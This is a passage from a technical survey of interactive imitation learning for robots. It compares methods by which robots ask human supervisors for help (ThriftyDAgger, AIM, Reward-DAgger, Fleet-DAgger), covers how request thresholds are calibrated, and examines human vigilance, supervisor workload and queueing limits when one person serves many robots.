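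On a humanoid, it may be better to apply the penalty later. *ROVE* applies it at the end of the operator's hesitant phase, so the hesitation counts as part of the failure. With other settings equal, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover reduced success on the whiteboard task from 65% to 50%, though that is a difference of only three attempts in 20.

### Showing the supervisor what comes next

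Another remedy is to help people step in sooner. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) show the supervisor of a simulated car the path the car would follow if it repeated its current action for ten steps. The path appears as a line of dots, updated once a second. If it ends in a collision, the supervisor takes over for those ten steps.

The program then reuses this one correction at each of the first L predicted positions. It trains the policy to make the correction more likely relative to the learner's action, on the assumption that the supervisor would prefer the correction there too. A larger L covers more of the dangerous stretch, but the correction becomes less appropriate further along. Performance peaked at L = 4, or 0.4 seconds ahead.

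With a human supervisor, the method reached a success rate of 76% after 10,000 steps, 2,900 of them under human control. ThriftyDAgger reached 45% with 3,200 human steps, and Spencer and colleagues' method reached 1% with 6,900. With a stand-in supervisor, copying the corrections without using the preferences cut success from 81% to 42%, so the preview alone does not explain the gain. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only in simulation and assumed optimal corrections. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the participants' scores in the Q-OIL study.

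*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a real robot arm. A headset shows the operator the arm's planned motion for the next 1.5 seconds, drawn in the actual workspace and updated every half second. The robot keeps planning when the operator takes over. The program pairs each plan the operator rejects with the motion that was carried out from the same position, and trains the policy to prefer that motion. Because both start from the same position, the program does not need to estimate whether an old correction still applies.

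With five attempts' worth of corrections per task, this method averaged 70.3% success over four tasks, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger. With a larger pretrained policy on three of the tasks, it averaged 76.9%, compared with 57.8%. These comparisons change two things at once, because HG-DAgger's operator also had no preview. Jiang and colleagues separated the two changes in the setting with the fewest demonstrations. The table shows their success rates averaged over the four tasks, with each figure based on 100 test runs.

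| Corrections collected | Learner copies them | Learner prefers them to the rejected plans |
|---|---|---|
| Without a preview | 37% | 31% |
| With a preview | 40% | 54% |
| Three attempts without, two with | 52% | 12% |

The preview made little difference to a learner trained by copying. Mixing both kinds of correction helped that learner almost as much as the whole new method, but it ruined the learner trained on preferences, and the paper gives no clear reason. Each figure is based on corrections from only five attempts per task, so a few awkward takeovers could have shifted it considerably.

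The preview had a clearer effect on how the robot moved. When policies copied corrections made without a preview, they performed 214 needless recovery movements, such as backing away when nothing had gone wrong, in 120 successful attempts. With previewed corrections, the count was 21.

### The price of stepping in early

An early takeover prevents damage, but it also stops the learner before anyone can see whether it would have recovered. The supervisor's forecast then enters the training data as fact. Cai and colleagues' simplest predictor assumes that all other traffic stands still. Jiang and colleagues' robot normally carries out only the first third of a displayed plan before making a new one, so some of the motions that operators rejected would never have happened. Finding out how many would require letting some of these attempts continue, which is easy in a simulator but could be expensive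 on a real machine.

In a driving simulation, Spencer and colleagues used a stand-in for the human supervisor and varied how much it tolerated before intervening. An overeager supervisor took more actions to get the same result, because the learner never reached the states it could have learned most from. An overly passive one gave too little feedback. Intermediate tolerance gave the best results, and they advise supervisors who can be patient to intervene less.

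Waiting to step in does little harm when a robot arm is fumbling with a cube on a table. Waiting is also less risky if the learner can use the record of what happened before the takeover. But the supervisor still has to keep watching to catch the right moment, and where a mistake cannot be undone, they have to step in when they predict one, even if some takeovers turn out to be unnecessary.

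## When the learner decides to ask for help

In a robot-gated method, the learner decides when to ask for help, so the supervisor doesn't have to watch it. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger make this decision by predicting how far the learner's action will differ from the supervisor's. Hoque and colleagues consider this a poor guide, because a large difference may do no harm while the gripper moves through empty space, and a small one can ruin the attempt when the gripper is closing on the ring. Newer methods therefore use other signals, though each also misses certain states.

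### Three signals and the states they miss

One signal comes from an ensemble, a group of policies trained for the same job. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, trained five or ten neural networks on the same task and compared the actions they proposed. In states close to the recorded ones, the networks propose much the same action. Further away, the data no longer constrain them and their proposals spread out, so the variance of the proposals indicates how unfamiliar a state is. In EnsembleDAgger, the learner may act only if

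variance of the proposals ≤ χ and ‖average proposal − supervisor's action‖² ≤ τ,

where χ and τ are thresholds chosen in advance. Checking the second condition requires the supervisor's action, so it cannot tell a robot when to call someone who is busy elsewhere. The variance can.

Menda and colleagues also found the variance to be the better test. In a simulation of balancing a pendulum upright, they used each condition alone to choose an equally large set of states in which the learner could act. The variance condition allowed states near the recorded ones. The other condition, which compares the learner's action with the supervisor's, also allowed scattered, often dangerous states in which the two actions matched by chance.

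An ensemble misses states that are both familiar and dangerous. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks regularly take the supervisor close to danger, so the recordings contain many examples from the places where an error does the most harm. Every demonstration of the ring task includes lowering the ring over the peg, so five networks may agree closely on an action that is slightly wrong. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, show a case from a driving simulator in which a car in front suddenly turned right. The supervisor judged that a takeover was necessary, but the ensemble's variance stayed below the threshold.

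The idea is still used for vision-language-action models, which are large pretrained policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) perturbs one pretrained model and measures how much the resulting actions disagree, which avoids training a separate ensemble.

A second signal is the estimated risk that the learner will fail the task if it continues from its current state. This can flag a ring wedged against the peg even if the learner has been in that state many times. But the estimate is based on past attempts, so it is unreliable in states unlike any of them. If the ring has rolled somewhere new, the program may predict a good chance of success without good reason.

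Cai and colleagues use a third signal in their method AIM, in which a program learns to predict whether the supervisor would take over. They assume that people take over when the learner's action differs clearly from their own. AIM ignores differences below a certain size, so it can miss states where a small deviation can cause a collision, such as a narrow gap between traffic cones.

### How ThriftyDAgger sets its thresholds

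ThriftyDAgger combines novelty with risk. It starts by using behaviour cloning to train five policies, each on a different random resampling of the supervisor's data. It then measures each state's novelty by computing the variance of each part of the action across the five policies and averaging these variances.

The risk measure is based on an estimate of success. Let Q(s, a) be the estimated chance that the learner completes the task if it takes action a in state s and then follows its own policy. The program trains Q towards the target

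1 if the task is complete in s, and otherwise γ·Q(s′, learner's action in s′),

where s′ is the next state and γ = 0.9999. In this way, success at the end of an attempt gradually raises the estimates for the states that led there. The discount γ takes less than 2% off over a full attempt of 175 steps, so Q is close to an ordinary probability. Risk is then 1 − Q for the action the learner is about to take.

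Q has to reflect what the learner can do alone, so on the ring task the robot makes ten test attempts without help after every 2,000 training steps. A program has to recognise whether each attempt succeeded, and the people running the robot have to accept that some will fail.

The robot calls the supervisor if

novelty > δ(ask) or risk > β(ask).

It takes control back only if

‖learner's action − supervisor's action‖² < δ(back) and risk < β(back).

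The human takes over if either measure is alarming, but hands back control only when both are satisfactory. As in LazyDAgger, the stricter conditions for handing back control prevent rapid switching between the human and the learner.

The user chooses an intervention budget, the share of time steps at which the robot should ask for help, and the program calculates these four thresholds. With the 1% budget that Hoque and colleagues used, it sets β(ask) so that only 1% of the states the learner has visited have a higher risk. With 5,000 states on record, that is roughly the fiftieth-highest risk. It sets δ(ask) from the novelty scores in the same way. For handing back, it uses the median risk of the learner's states and the average difference between the two actions in states where the supervisor was in control. After every attempt, it recalculates the thresholds for asking and the risk threshold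 for handing back.

The novelty and risk signals each have a target rate of 1% of steps, so the robot can ask for help at up to 2% of steps if the two never coincide. On the ring task, novelty triggered a request at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%.

The budget limits how often takeovers begin, but not how long they last. Across the 10,000 training steps of the ring task, the supervisor took over 84 times and performed 4,153 actions, or about 49 per takeover. So with a budget of 1%, a person was in control 42% of the time. Raising the risk threshold for handing back control would shorten the takeovers, but Hoque and colleagues do not report how that would affect learning.

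### The ring and cable experiments

On the ring task, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts and HG-DAgger's in 57, but ThriftyDAgger's also learned from far more corrections. HG-DAgger's supervisor performed only 1,705 actions in the same number of steps, so part of the lead may come from the extra data. The amount of data cannot explain the whole lead, though, because a version of ThriftyDAgger without the novelty signal received 2,555 corrective actions and succeeded in only 49 attempts. A version without the risk signal also succeeded in 49.

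These two reduced versions performed equally well alone, so it is fair to compare how well the learner can use each signal to decide when to ask for help. With a supervisor available after training, the version that relied on risk completed 12 of 20 attempts, the version that relied on novelty completed 18, and the full method completed all 20. Novelty seems to have been better for identifying when the learner needed help on this task, though 20 attempts is a small sample.

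If the round-trip latency is L steps, a successful training attempt takes 0.88L + 43.6 steps of the supervisor's time under ThriftyDAgger and 1.49L + 20.3 under HG-DAgger. ThriftyDAgger therefore takes less of the supervisor's time only if L exceeds 23.3/0.61, or about 38 steps.

Hoque and colleagues calculate these averages from successful attempts only, because failed attempts run to the step limit and would distort them. But a supervisor spends time on failed attempts too, and the paper's appendix gives totals that include them. The table shows how the break-even point depends on what one counts.

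| What the count includes | ThriftyDAgger | HG-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger is cheaper if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, per successful attempt | 0.88L + 43.6 | 1.49L + 20.3 | L is above 38 |
| Ring, all of training | 84L + 4,153 | 124L + 1,705 | L is above 61 |
| Ring, per successful attempt, with watching | 0.88L + 43.6 | 1.49L + 117.4 | always |
| Cable, per successful attempt | 1.42L + 15.2 | 1.55L + 13.9 | L is above 10 |

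A latency of 38 steps is long for the ring task. In the user study with three robots, participants spent about two seconds of control time per action, so 38 actions would take over a minute. Most takeover times measured in drivers are far shorter, even if doubled to allow for the switch back. Unless time spent watching is counted, HG-DAgger probably took less of the supervisor's time.

This result reverses if watching counts as work. If each of the 97 steps that HG-DAgger's supervisor spends watching counts as much as an action, ThriftyDAgger takes less work at any latency. Even with instant switching, it takes less work once a step of watching counts about a quarter as much as an action. Whether ThriftyDAgger saves work therefore depends mostly on whether its supervisor can do something useful between calls.

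The appendix also reports that all 83 training attempts with HG-DAgger succeeded, while 10 of 86 with ThriftyDAgger failed. Nobody watched the robot under ThriftyDAgger, but a supervisor was available throughout. Some of the failed attempts may have run out of time, but in others the robot probably called for help too late or not at all.

In the cable experiment, a surgical robot had to lay a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs. Its policy received only a camera image 64 pixels square. After 25 demonstrations and 1,500 training steps, ThriftyDAgger succeeded without help in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10, a difference that could easily be chance. The robot took about one action a second under human control, so ThriftyDAgger takes less of the person's time than HG-DAgger once a round trip from other work to the robot and back lasts about ten seconds, which is quite plausible.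 During training, 2 of ThriftyDAgger's 21 attempts failed, compared with none of HG-DAgger's 20.

On a third task, stacking one simulated block on another, HG-DAgger succeeded more often this time, in 56 of 100 attempts against ThriftyDAgger's 52. ThriftyDAgger again needed fewer takeovers (153 against 201) but more supervisor actions. Nine of its 120 training attempts failed, compared with one of HG-DAgger's 125.

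### Predicting what the supervisor would do

AIM replaces novelty and risk with a single score, Q(s, a), which is high if the supervisor would probably take over when the learner is about to take action a in state s. (This Q has nothing to do with success.) Training begins with one or two attempts in which the supervisor watches and intervenes as in HG-DAgger. The program then fits Q to the states in which the supervisor acted by minimising

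average of [Q(s, supervisor's action) + 1]² + average of f·[Q(s, learner's action) − 1]².

The factor f is 1 if the squared difference between the two actions exceeds a threshold ε, and 0 otherwise. The first part pulls the score for the supervisor's action towards −1, and the second pulls the score for the learner's action towards +1, but only where the learner clearly deviates. Because ε is the average squared difference over the supervisor's data, a smaller-than-average deviation never counts as a reason to call for help.

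These labels exist only for states in which the supervisor has acted. To extend the scores to other states, the program adds a second loss, which pulls Q(s, a) towards γ times the highest score available in the next state. A state that tends to lead to a deviation then gets a higher score before the deviation occurs. When Cai and colleagues removed the second loss, the trained policy's success rate in a driving simulator fell from 82% to 57%.

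The learner asks for help when a state's score exceeds a threshold, set so that 5% of its past states score higher. It takes control back when the two actions differ by no more than ε. As the learner improves, f becomes 0 in more states and their scores move towards −1. On a short test road with traffic cones and a roadblock, AIM asked for help only near the obstacles after 2,000 training steps. After 4,000 steps it no longer asked at all, while ThriftyDAgger still asked near the obstacles.

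The main comparison used MetaDrive, a simulator in which a car has to reach its destination through heavy traffic. Cai and colleagues limited every method to 2,000 "expert-involved" steps, during which the supervisor either acts or has to watch.

| Method | Steps under the supervisor's control | All training steps | Success without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 2,000 | 2,000 | 33% |
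| HG-DAgger | 900 | 2,000 | 61% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 2,000 | 3,600 | 60% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 2,000 | 9,500 | 58% |
| AIM | 1,900 | 7,700 | 82% |

AIM's policy came close to the success rate of its supervisor, which was 84%. That supervisor was a trained program, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no study with people. In the opening attempts, the program took over whenever its action differed from the learner's by more than a threshold. AIM derives its labels from the same rule, so the test suited it unusually well. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to take over after progress has stalled, so AIM might be less accurate at predicting when people take over.

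Under the limit of 2,000 steps, a step of watching also counts the same as a step of acting, and switching between them counts for nothing. HG-DAgger's supervisor watches everything, so its 2,000 steps of attention covered only 2,000 steps of driving, and the supervisor was in control for 900 of them. The robot-gated methods used the supervisor's attention only for corrections, so ThriftyDAgger got more than twice as many corrections as HG-DAgger and nearly five times as much driving. The limit is a reasonable way to measure a person's time, but because of it the table does not show which method learns most from a given amount of experience.

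Even with these advantages, ThriftyDAgger finished slightly behind HG-DAgger in MetaDrive (58% against 61%), though the gap is small compared with the variation between training runs. ThriftyDAgger was well ahead on the ring task, and again in a second test in the same paper, where an agent navigated a grid of rooms (42% against 20%). A general ranking is hard to see in these results, which vary with the task, the supervisor and how human attention is counted.

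If people respond to stalled progress, a robot could also use progress to decide when to ask for help. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a pretrained model to estimate, from the camera images and the written instruction, how much of the task is done, from 0 to 1. The robot calls for help if this estimate drops sharply over a short window, as when an object slips from the gripper, or stops rising over a longer one, as when the gripper repeatedly misses. This method does not need access to the policy, so nobody has to retrain the model when the policy changes.

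Li and colleagues compared how well different methods detect failures on four simulated tasks, with 150 test attempts each. They scored each method by averaging the share of failed attempts in which it called for help and the share of successful attempts in which it did not. Reward-DAgger's best setting scored at least 0.96 on every task, higher than ThriftyDAgger and the other methods. A method can score 0.96 and still miss up to 8% of failures. The score also credits calls that come too late to help, although Li and colleagues report timing separately. Late calls are a particular risk when the trigger is a sharp drop in progress, which only becomes visible once something has gone wrong.

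### Why a budget does not limit missed calls

A budget makes the supervisor's workload more predictable, but the number of calls it allows does not depend on how many the learner needs. Suppose a learner takes 10,000 steps with a budget of 1%, so it calls for help in the 100 states with the highest scores. If only 30 states needed help, at least 70 calls were unnecessary. If 400 states needed help, the learner missed at least 300 of them, unless some takeovers covered several at once.

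Two robots with the same budget for help can also miss different moments when they need it. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) let a simulated robot arm hand single decisions to a separately trained policy that served as the supervisor. A small network predicted how far the robot's next action would be from the supervisor's, and the robot asked for help when the predicted distance was large. With one of the models tested, the robot asked at 49% of its decisions and succeeded in 72.0% of attempts. It succeeded in 65.5% when it asked equally often but at random moments, and in 62.8% without help. In one of the four groups of tasks, random help did not raise success, although the supervisor made 43% of the decisions.

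A fixed budget can also keep the supervisor busy after the learner has improved. If the program keeps recalculating the threshold from the states the learner now visits, some percentage of those states will always lie above it, however easy they have become. When Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025) tried recalibrating the threshold during training in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, the rate of requests stayed roughly constant instead of falling, so they set the threshold only once, with the first policy.

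One method measures a state's novelty as its distance from the nearest states the supervisor has already labelled. The robot completes each attempt alone. Afterwards, the supervisor labels only the states whose novelty exceeds a threshold, and can do so in one sitting. On simulated robots, the method cut the number of labels by up to 96% compared with DAgger and up to 65% compared with earlier selective methods, with rewards at least as high as the supervisor's. The method does not suit a robot that needs rescuing during an attempt.

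### Calibrated requests

Firouzkouhi and colleagues set their threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method now common for this purpose. Suppose a program has recorded 99 scores and the next one comes from the same source. The new score is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 gaps below, between and above the old ones. Five of these gaps lie above the 95th-smallest score, so the new score has a 5% chance of exceeding a threshold placed there. The method works for any kind of score and any distribution.

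The effect of such a threshold depends on where the recorded scores come from. Firouzkouhi and colleagues used scores from states that the learning robot visited, so the threshold limits how often the robot asks for help. They acknowledge that this limit is only approximate, because neighbouring states within an attempt resemble each other and the policy changes during training.

Other work sets the threshold using scores from successful attempts. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) sets a threshold that keeps the chance of a false alarm at any point in a new successful attempt below a chosen limit. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) sets its threshold in a similar way, using only normal runs of a two-armed robot. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) varies the threshold during an attempt and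 stops the robot when its estimated chance of success is too low for that stage.

A limit on false alarms helps a supervisor who has other work to do, but it does not limit how many failures the monitor misses, since a monitor that never raised an alarm would meet it. The number of failures these monitors catch depends on how well their scores separate bad runs from good ones, which only tests on actual failures can show.

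Reducing false alarms can even increase the number of missed calls for help. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) first flags unusual images, then passes them to a model that interprets pictures and text, which discards harmless changes in the scene and keeps those that threaten the task. This should spare the supervisor some pointless interruptions. But the second stage cannot catch a failure that the first stage missed, and it may discard a real one that the first stage flagged.

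Limiting missed calls for help directly requires examples of states in which the robot should have called. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) reviewed recordings of a robot arm in a toy kitchen and marked every step at which the proposed action did not advance the task. They then set a conformal threshold on the uncertainty of the vision-language-action model controlling the arm, aiming to miss at most 20% of the marked steps.

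The threshold met this guarantee, catching about 82% of them, because the robot called for help so often. Only 32% of its calls were justified, so a supervisor would have answered about two needless calls for every useful one.

Karli and colleagues also trained a small network on the same labels, and it did much better. It used the whole sequence of uncertainties within each step instead of a single value. It caught 78% of the marked steps, and 80% of its calls for help were justified, though it came with no guarantee. When the network learned only from whether each attempt had succeeded, which takes much less work to record, it caught 19%. Its performance depended mostly on the detailed labels, which took human time that neither burden formula includes.

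Liu and colleagues take another route and set the threshold from the share of tasks that the user allows to fail. Their program tries K candidate thresholds. With each one, the robot attempts N tasks with the supervisor on call, and the program counts the failures, F. It accepts the threshold only if so few failures would be very unlikely at a true failure rate equal to the allowed limit ε:

Pr(Binomial(N, ε) ≤ F) ≤ δ/K.

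Here δ is the accepted chance of approving any threshold that is not good enough. Among the approved thresholds, the program picks the one that leads to the fewest requests for help. This limits the damage from missed requests without anyone deciding which states needed help.

The method met its target in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task group, and in the twelfth it reached 78.9% instead of 80%. But the targets were modest, and the robot needed a lot of help to meet them. On the longest tasks, one model handed over 66% of its decisions and still succeeded in only 43% of attempts, against a target of 40%.

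Calibration also uses the supervisor. With ten candidate thresholds, 100 tasks for each, an allowed failure rate of 20% and δ = 5%, a threshold passes only if no more than nine of its 100 attempts fail. Testing all ten takes 1,000 attempts with someone available to help. Liu and colleagues could run this many tests because their supervisor was a program. They also have to repeat the calibration with fresh tasks whenever the robot adds corrections to its memory, since these change its behaviour.

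All these guarantees assume that the calibration data resemble what the robot meets later. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* notes that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operator behaviour, among other things, can break this assumption. When Karli and colleagues moved objects or introduced new ones, the conformal thresholds still caught most of the steps where the robot needed help, but they raised so many false alarms that overall accuracy was close to chance. The assumption is especially hard to meet while the learner is training, because every round of corrections changes the policy that produced the calibration data.

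A program can keep up with a changing learner by adjusting the threshold after each takeover. Zhao and colleagues' program compares the supervisor's first few actions with what the robot was doing. If the supervisor begins by undoing the robot's last movement, the robot probably called for help too late, and the program lowers the threshold. If the robot would have chosen nearly the same actions as the supervisor, it probably called too early, and the program raises the threshold. This requires no extra work from the supervisor. But an attempt without a call leaves the threshold unchanged, even if the attempt fails. Someone has to review the recordings of attempts without a call to find out what the robot missed.

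## Supervisor attention: watching one learner and serving many

A supervisor spends time acting and watching, but the burden formulas count only the acting and the switching. Few studies measure both acting and watching. The ThriftyDAgger user study did, and it also gave each supervisor more than one robot.

### Three robots and a card game

Hoque and colleagues had ten people aged 18 to 37, some with no experience of robotics, supervise three simulated robots at once on the ring task. Everyone tried four methods in random order, each for 350 time steps. In each step, every robot working alone took one action, and the participant chose one action for the robot they were controlling.

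With the three robot-gated methods, participants played the card-matching game until a chime signaled that a robot needed help. If several robots requested help, participants helped them in the order of their requests. With HG-DAgger, participants played no game. They watched videos of all three robots and decided for themselves when to take over.

| Average per session | ThriftyDAgger | HG-DAgger |
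|---|---|---|
| Rings threaded | 9.2 | 5.1 |
| Takeovers | 7.9 | 10.6 |
| Supervisor actions | 179 | 198 |
| Time in control of a robot | 365 s | 533 s |
| Rest of the session | 260 s, for the game | 260 s, watching |

Under both HG-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger, participants had about 260 seconds in which they were not controlling a robot. HG-DAgger required their attention during those seconds too, so threading 5.1 rings took 793 seconds of attention, or 155 seconds per ring. ThriftyDAgger took about 40 seconds of control per ring, and in the remaining time participants found 33 pairs of cards, compared with 21 under LazyDAgger, the next best method. The difference in seconds is somewhat inflated because the computer ran more slowly when drawing all three robots for HG-DAgger.

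HG-DAgger did worse even though its supervisors could see everything and had nothing else to do. The step counts suggest a reason. Three robots running for 350 steps make 1,050 robot steps. The robots moved in about 1,032 of these under HG-DAgger and 973 under ThriftyDAgger, where they spent the other 77 waiting for help. Many of the movements under HG-DAgger probably achieved nothing because the participant was busy with another robot or had not noticed the problem. Participants found it cumbersome to keep track of all three robots, and they rated HG-DAgger as more demanding and more frustrating than ThriftyDAgger.

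Relieving people of watching was not enough alone. LazyDAgger also requested help, and its robots threaded 5.1 rings as well. ThriftyDAgger's advantage over LazyDAgger must come from when it requested help and how long it kept the supervisor involved.

### Why people watch badly

The HG-DAgger sessions lasted only 13 minutes, too short to show how attention changes over a long watch. Mackworth (1948) tested a two-hour watch in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*. Observers watched a pointer that jumped once a second around a blank dial, and they had to report the occasional double jump, which occurred 12 times each half hour. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and 26 to 28% in each later one, so most of the decline came early.

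A robot dropping a ring is easier to see than a double jump, so these percentages do not apply directly to watching a robot. But failures become rarer as a learner improves, and people are worse at finding rare things. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

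Some of these misses were hasty key presses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found far fewer misses when people could correct their previous answer. A supervisor can sometimes correct a miss by taking over a moment late, if the learner's mistake is reversible.

If the miss rates from the luggage task did apply to a robot, its supervisor would miss a larger share of failures as the robot improved and failures became rarer, but would miss fewer in total. With 50 failures in 100 attempts and a miss rate of 7%, the supervisor would overlook 3.5 failures on average. With one failure in 100 attempts and a miss rate of 30%, the supervisor would overlook 0.3.

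People also watch less carefully when they have come to trust a machine. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested this in a simple flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to step in when it missed a fault. For some participants the system's reliability stayed constant, and for others it alternated between high and low. Those with the constant system caught about 33% of its failures, while those with the alternating system caught about 82%. When watching the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very well with either system. A steady record of success seems to harm monitoring most when the supervisor has other work to do.

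A driver supervising an automated car may not act even when looking at a hazard. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After about half an hour, a stationary car or a large bag appeared in the lane, and the automation did not avoid it. Twenty-one people (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the drivers had been told about the system's limits. They apparently expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

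When the US road safety regulator NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in 2024, 109 crashes had enough data to judge how long the hazard had been visible. In 59 of them, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds before the crash, and in 19 of those for at least ten. Five seconds is well above the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. The sample contains only crashes, so it cannot show how often drivers stepped in successfully.

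### How many learners one person can serve

If learners call for help, a supervisor can spend the time between calls on other learners. The usual estimate of how many one person can serve is the fan-out, which Olsen and Wood (2004) examined in *Fan-out: Measuring Human Control of Multiple Robots*. It depends on the neglect time, which is how long a learner works usefully on its own, and the interaction time, which is how long each round of help takes:

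fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time.

A learner that works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help has a fan-out of (9 + 1)/1 = 10. Switching has to count as interaction time, so if the supervisor needs an extra half minute to understand the situation and later return to other work, the fan-out drops to (9 + 1.5)/1.5 = 7. A learner that needs continuous watching has no neglect time, so its fan-out is 1.

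In the user study, a robot under ThriftyDAgger worked alone for about 100 steps per takeover and then needed about 23 supervisor actions, which gives a fan-out of 5.4 before counting the time to switch between robots. Each participant supervised only three robots, yet the robots still waited about ten steps per takeover. Fan-out is an upper limit that assumes perfect timing. Ten learners can keep one supervisor fully occupied without waiting only if each one calls for help just as the supervisor finishes with the previous one.

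Real calls come irregularly. A standard queueing model assumes that the times for working alone and for receiving help vary at random around their averages (with an exponential distribution) and that the supervisor takes calls in order. With N learners, the probability that k of them are waiting or receiving help is proportional to

N!/(N − k)! × (interaction time / neglect time)^k.

If a supervisor serves ten learners that each work for an average of nine minutes before needing help, and helping one takes an average of one minute, the probability that nobody needs help is 17%. The supervisor is busy the other 83% of the time and completes 0.83 interventions a minute. Each learner therefore gets help once every 12 minutes on average, working for nine of those minutes, waiting for two and receiving help for one. At least one learner is waiting 65% of the time.

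| Learners per supervisor | Supervisor busy | Average wait per call | Learners working at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 0.5 min | 4.3 |
| 10 | 83% | 2.0 min | 7.5 |
| 15 | 98% | 5.3 min | 8.8 |

Going from 10 learners to 15 adds only 1.3 working learners and leaves the supervisor almost no free time. With five learners, the supervisor is free half the time and answers calls quickly. Quick answers therefore require a supervisor who is idle much of the time.

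If ten supervisors share a pool of 100 learners instead of each serving ten, the average wait falls from two minutes to about 36 seconds, because a learner no longer has to wait for one particular supervisor while another is free.

This benefit disappears when learners fail together. Suppose a change in lighting confuses all ten of one supervisor's learners at once. The first gets help immediately and the last waits nine minutes, so the average wait is 4.5 minutes. The total wait for n simultaneous calls is n(n − 1)/2 minutes, so doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples it. A pool of ten supervisors with 100 failing learners does no better, since each supervisor still faces ten calls. Learners that share a policy are especially prone to failing together, because a situation that one can't handle is likely to be too hard for the others.

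### Deciding whom to help first

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies how to choose which robots to help when several need it, in a fleet that shares one policy and learns from every correction any of them receives. At each time step, a program gives every robot a priority score and sends free supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. A supervisor stays with a robot for a set minimum time, then continues if the robot still ranks high enough and otherwise moves to another. A robot with a score of zero gets no help even if a supervisor is free.

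The priority rule that Hoque and colleagues propose, C.U.R., puts robots in this order:

1. Robots that have failed in a way they cannot undo, such as falling over, and need a person to reset them.
2. Robots whose policy is uncertain, as measured by disagreement within an ensemble.
3. Robots that are likely to fail soon.

During an initial period, the rule does the opposite with failed robots and leaves them where they are. An untrained robot would soon fall over again, so the supervisors' time is better spent on corrections that improve the policy.

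To compare rules, the paper defines the return on human effort:

return = (M/N) × total reward / (1 + total supervisor time spent helping),

where M is the number of supervisors and N the number of robots. In the experiments, each completed task earns a reward of 1. The 1 in the denominator only prevents division by zero. Apart from that, the measure is the reward per robot divided by the helping time per supervisor. It therefore doubles if twice as many supervisors share the same total amount of help. It also counts a supervisor who is waiting for a call as free of charge, although an employer has to pay for those hours.

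The main test used 100 simulated robots and ten stand-in supervisors. The three tasks were walking with a humanoid robot, walking with a four-legged robot, and turning a cube with a robot hand. Over 10,000 time steps, C.U.R. achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the other rules.

That figure covers the training period, when supervisors were still helping. Hoque and colleagues then ran the trained policies for another 10,000 steps, with supervisors available only to reset failed robots. The table shows how many tasks the fleet completed.

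| Rule used in training | Humanoid | Four-legged robot | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resets only, no corrections | 0 | 33 | 70 |
| Random priority | 746 | 207 | 7,360 |
| Uncertain robots first, then failed ones | 618 | 257 | 3,032 |
| C.U.R. | 771 | 257 | 6,033 |

With a threshold that gave it about as much human time as C.U.R., the random rule produced nearly as good a humanoid policy and a better policy for the hand. So on these two tasks, choosing carefully which robots to help did little to improve the policies the fleet learned, though it did help the fleet get more done during training. On the four-legged robot, C.U.R. clearly outperformed random help.

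Varying the number of supervisors produced a result much like the queueing model's. With one supervisor for 100 robots, the robots failed faster than the supervisor could reset them, so the supervisor would do nothing but reset robots. On the two walking tasks, more supervisors led to more completed tasks, but increasing the number from 25 to 50 added little. The return was highest with ten supervisors, even though the formula favours larger teams.

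The minimum length of a takeover also affected the return. The return was lower with a minimum of one step than with five, and it fell again at 20 steps or more because long takeovers kept supervisors from helping other robots.

The advantage was much smaller in a test on real robots. Two of the researchers supervised four robot arms over the internet while the arms pushed cubes to target positions. They tested each of four rules in three runs of 250 steps. C.U.R. had the highest return and the fewest resets, by a small margin. Hoque and colleagues suggest two reasons. Predicting failures is harder from camera images than from a simulator's exact state. Also, a person may push the cube along any of several equally good routes, so a policy trained on these choices can be uncertain when it needs no help.

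The simulations also leave out most of what makes serving a fleet hard for a person. The simulated supervisors understand every robot's situation perfectly and switch between robots instantly. With a five-step minimum takeover and a round-trip latency of 30 steps, a supervisor who makes the shortest takeovers would spend only five of every 35 steps helping. Ten such people would provide as much help as 1.4 simulated supervisors. Rules that move supervisors less often would probably do better then. Hoque and colleagues list both assumptions as limitations, along with the assumption that the robots do not affect one another.

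### Remote assistance for driverless cars

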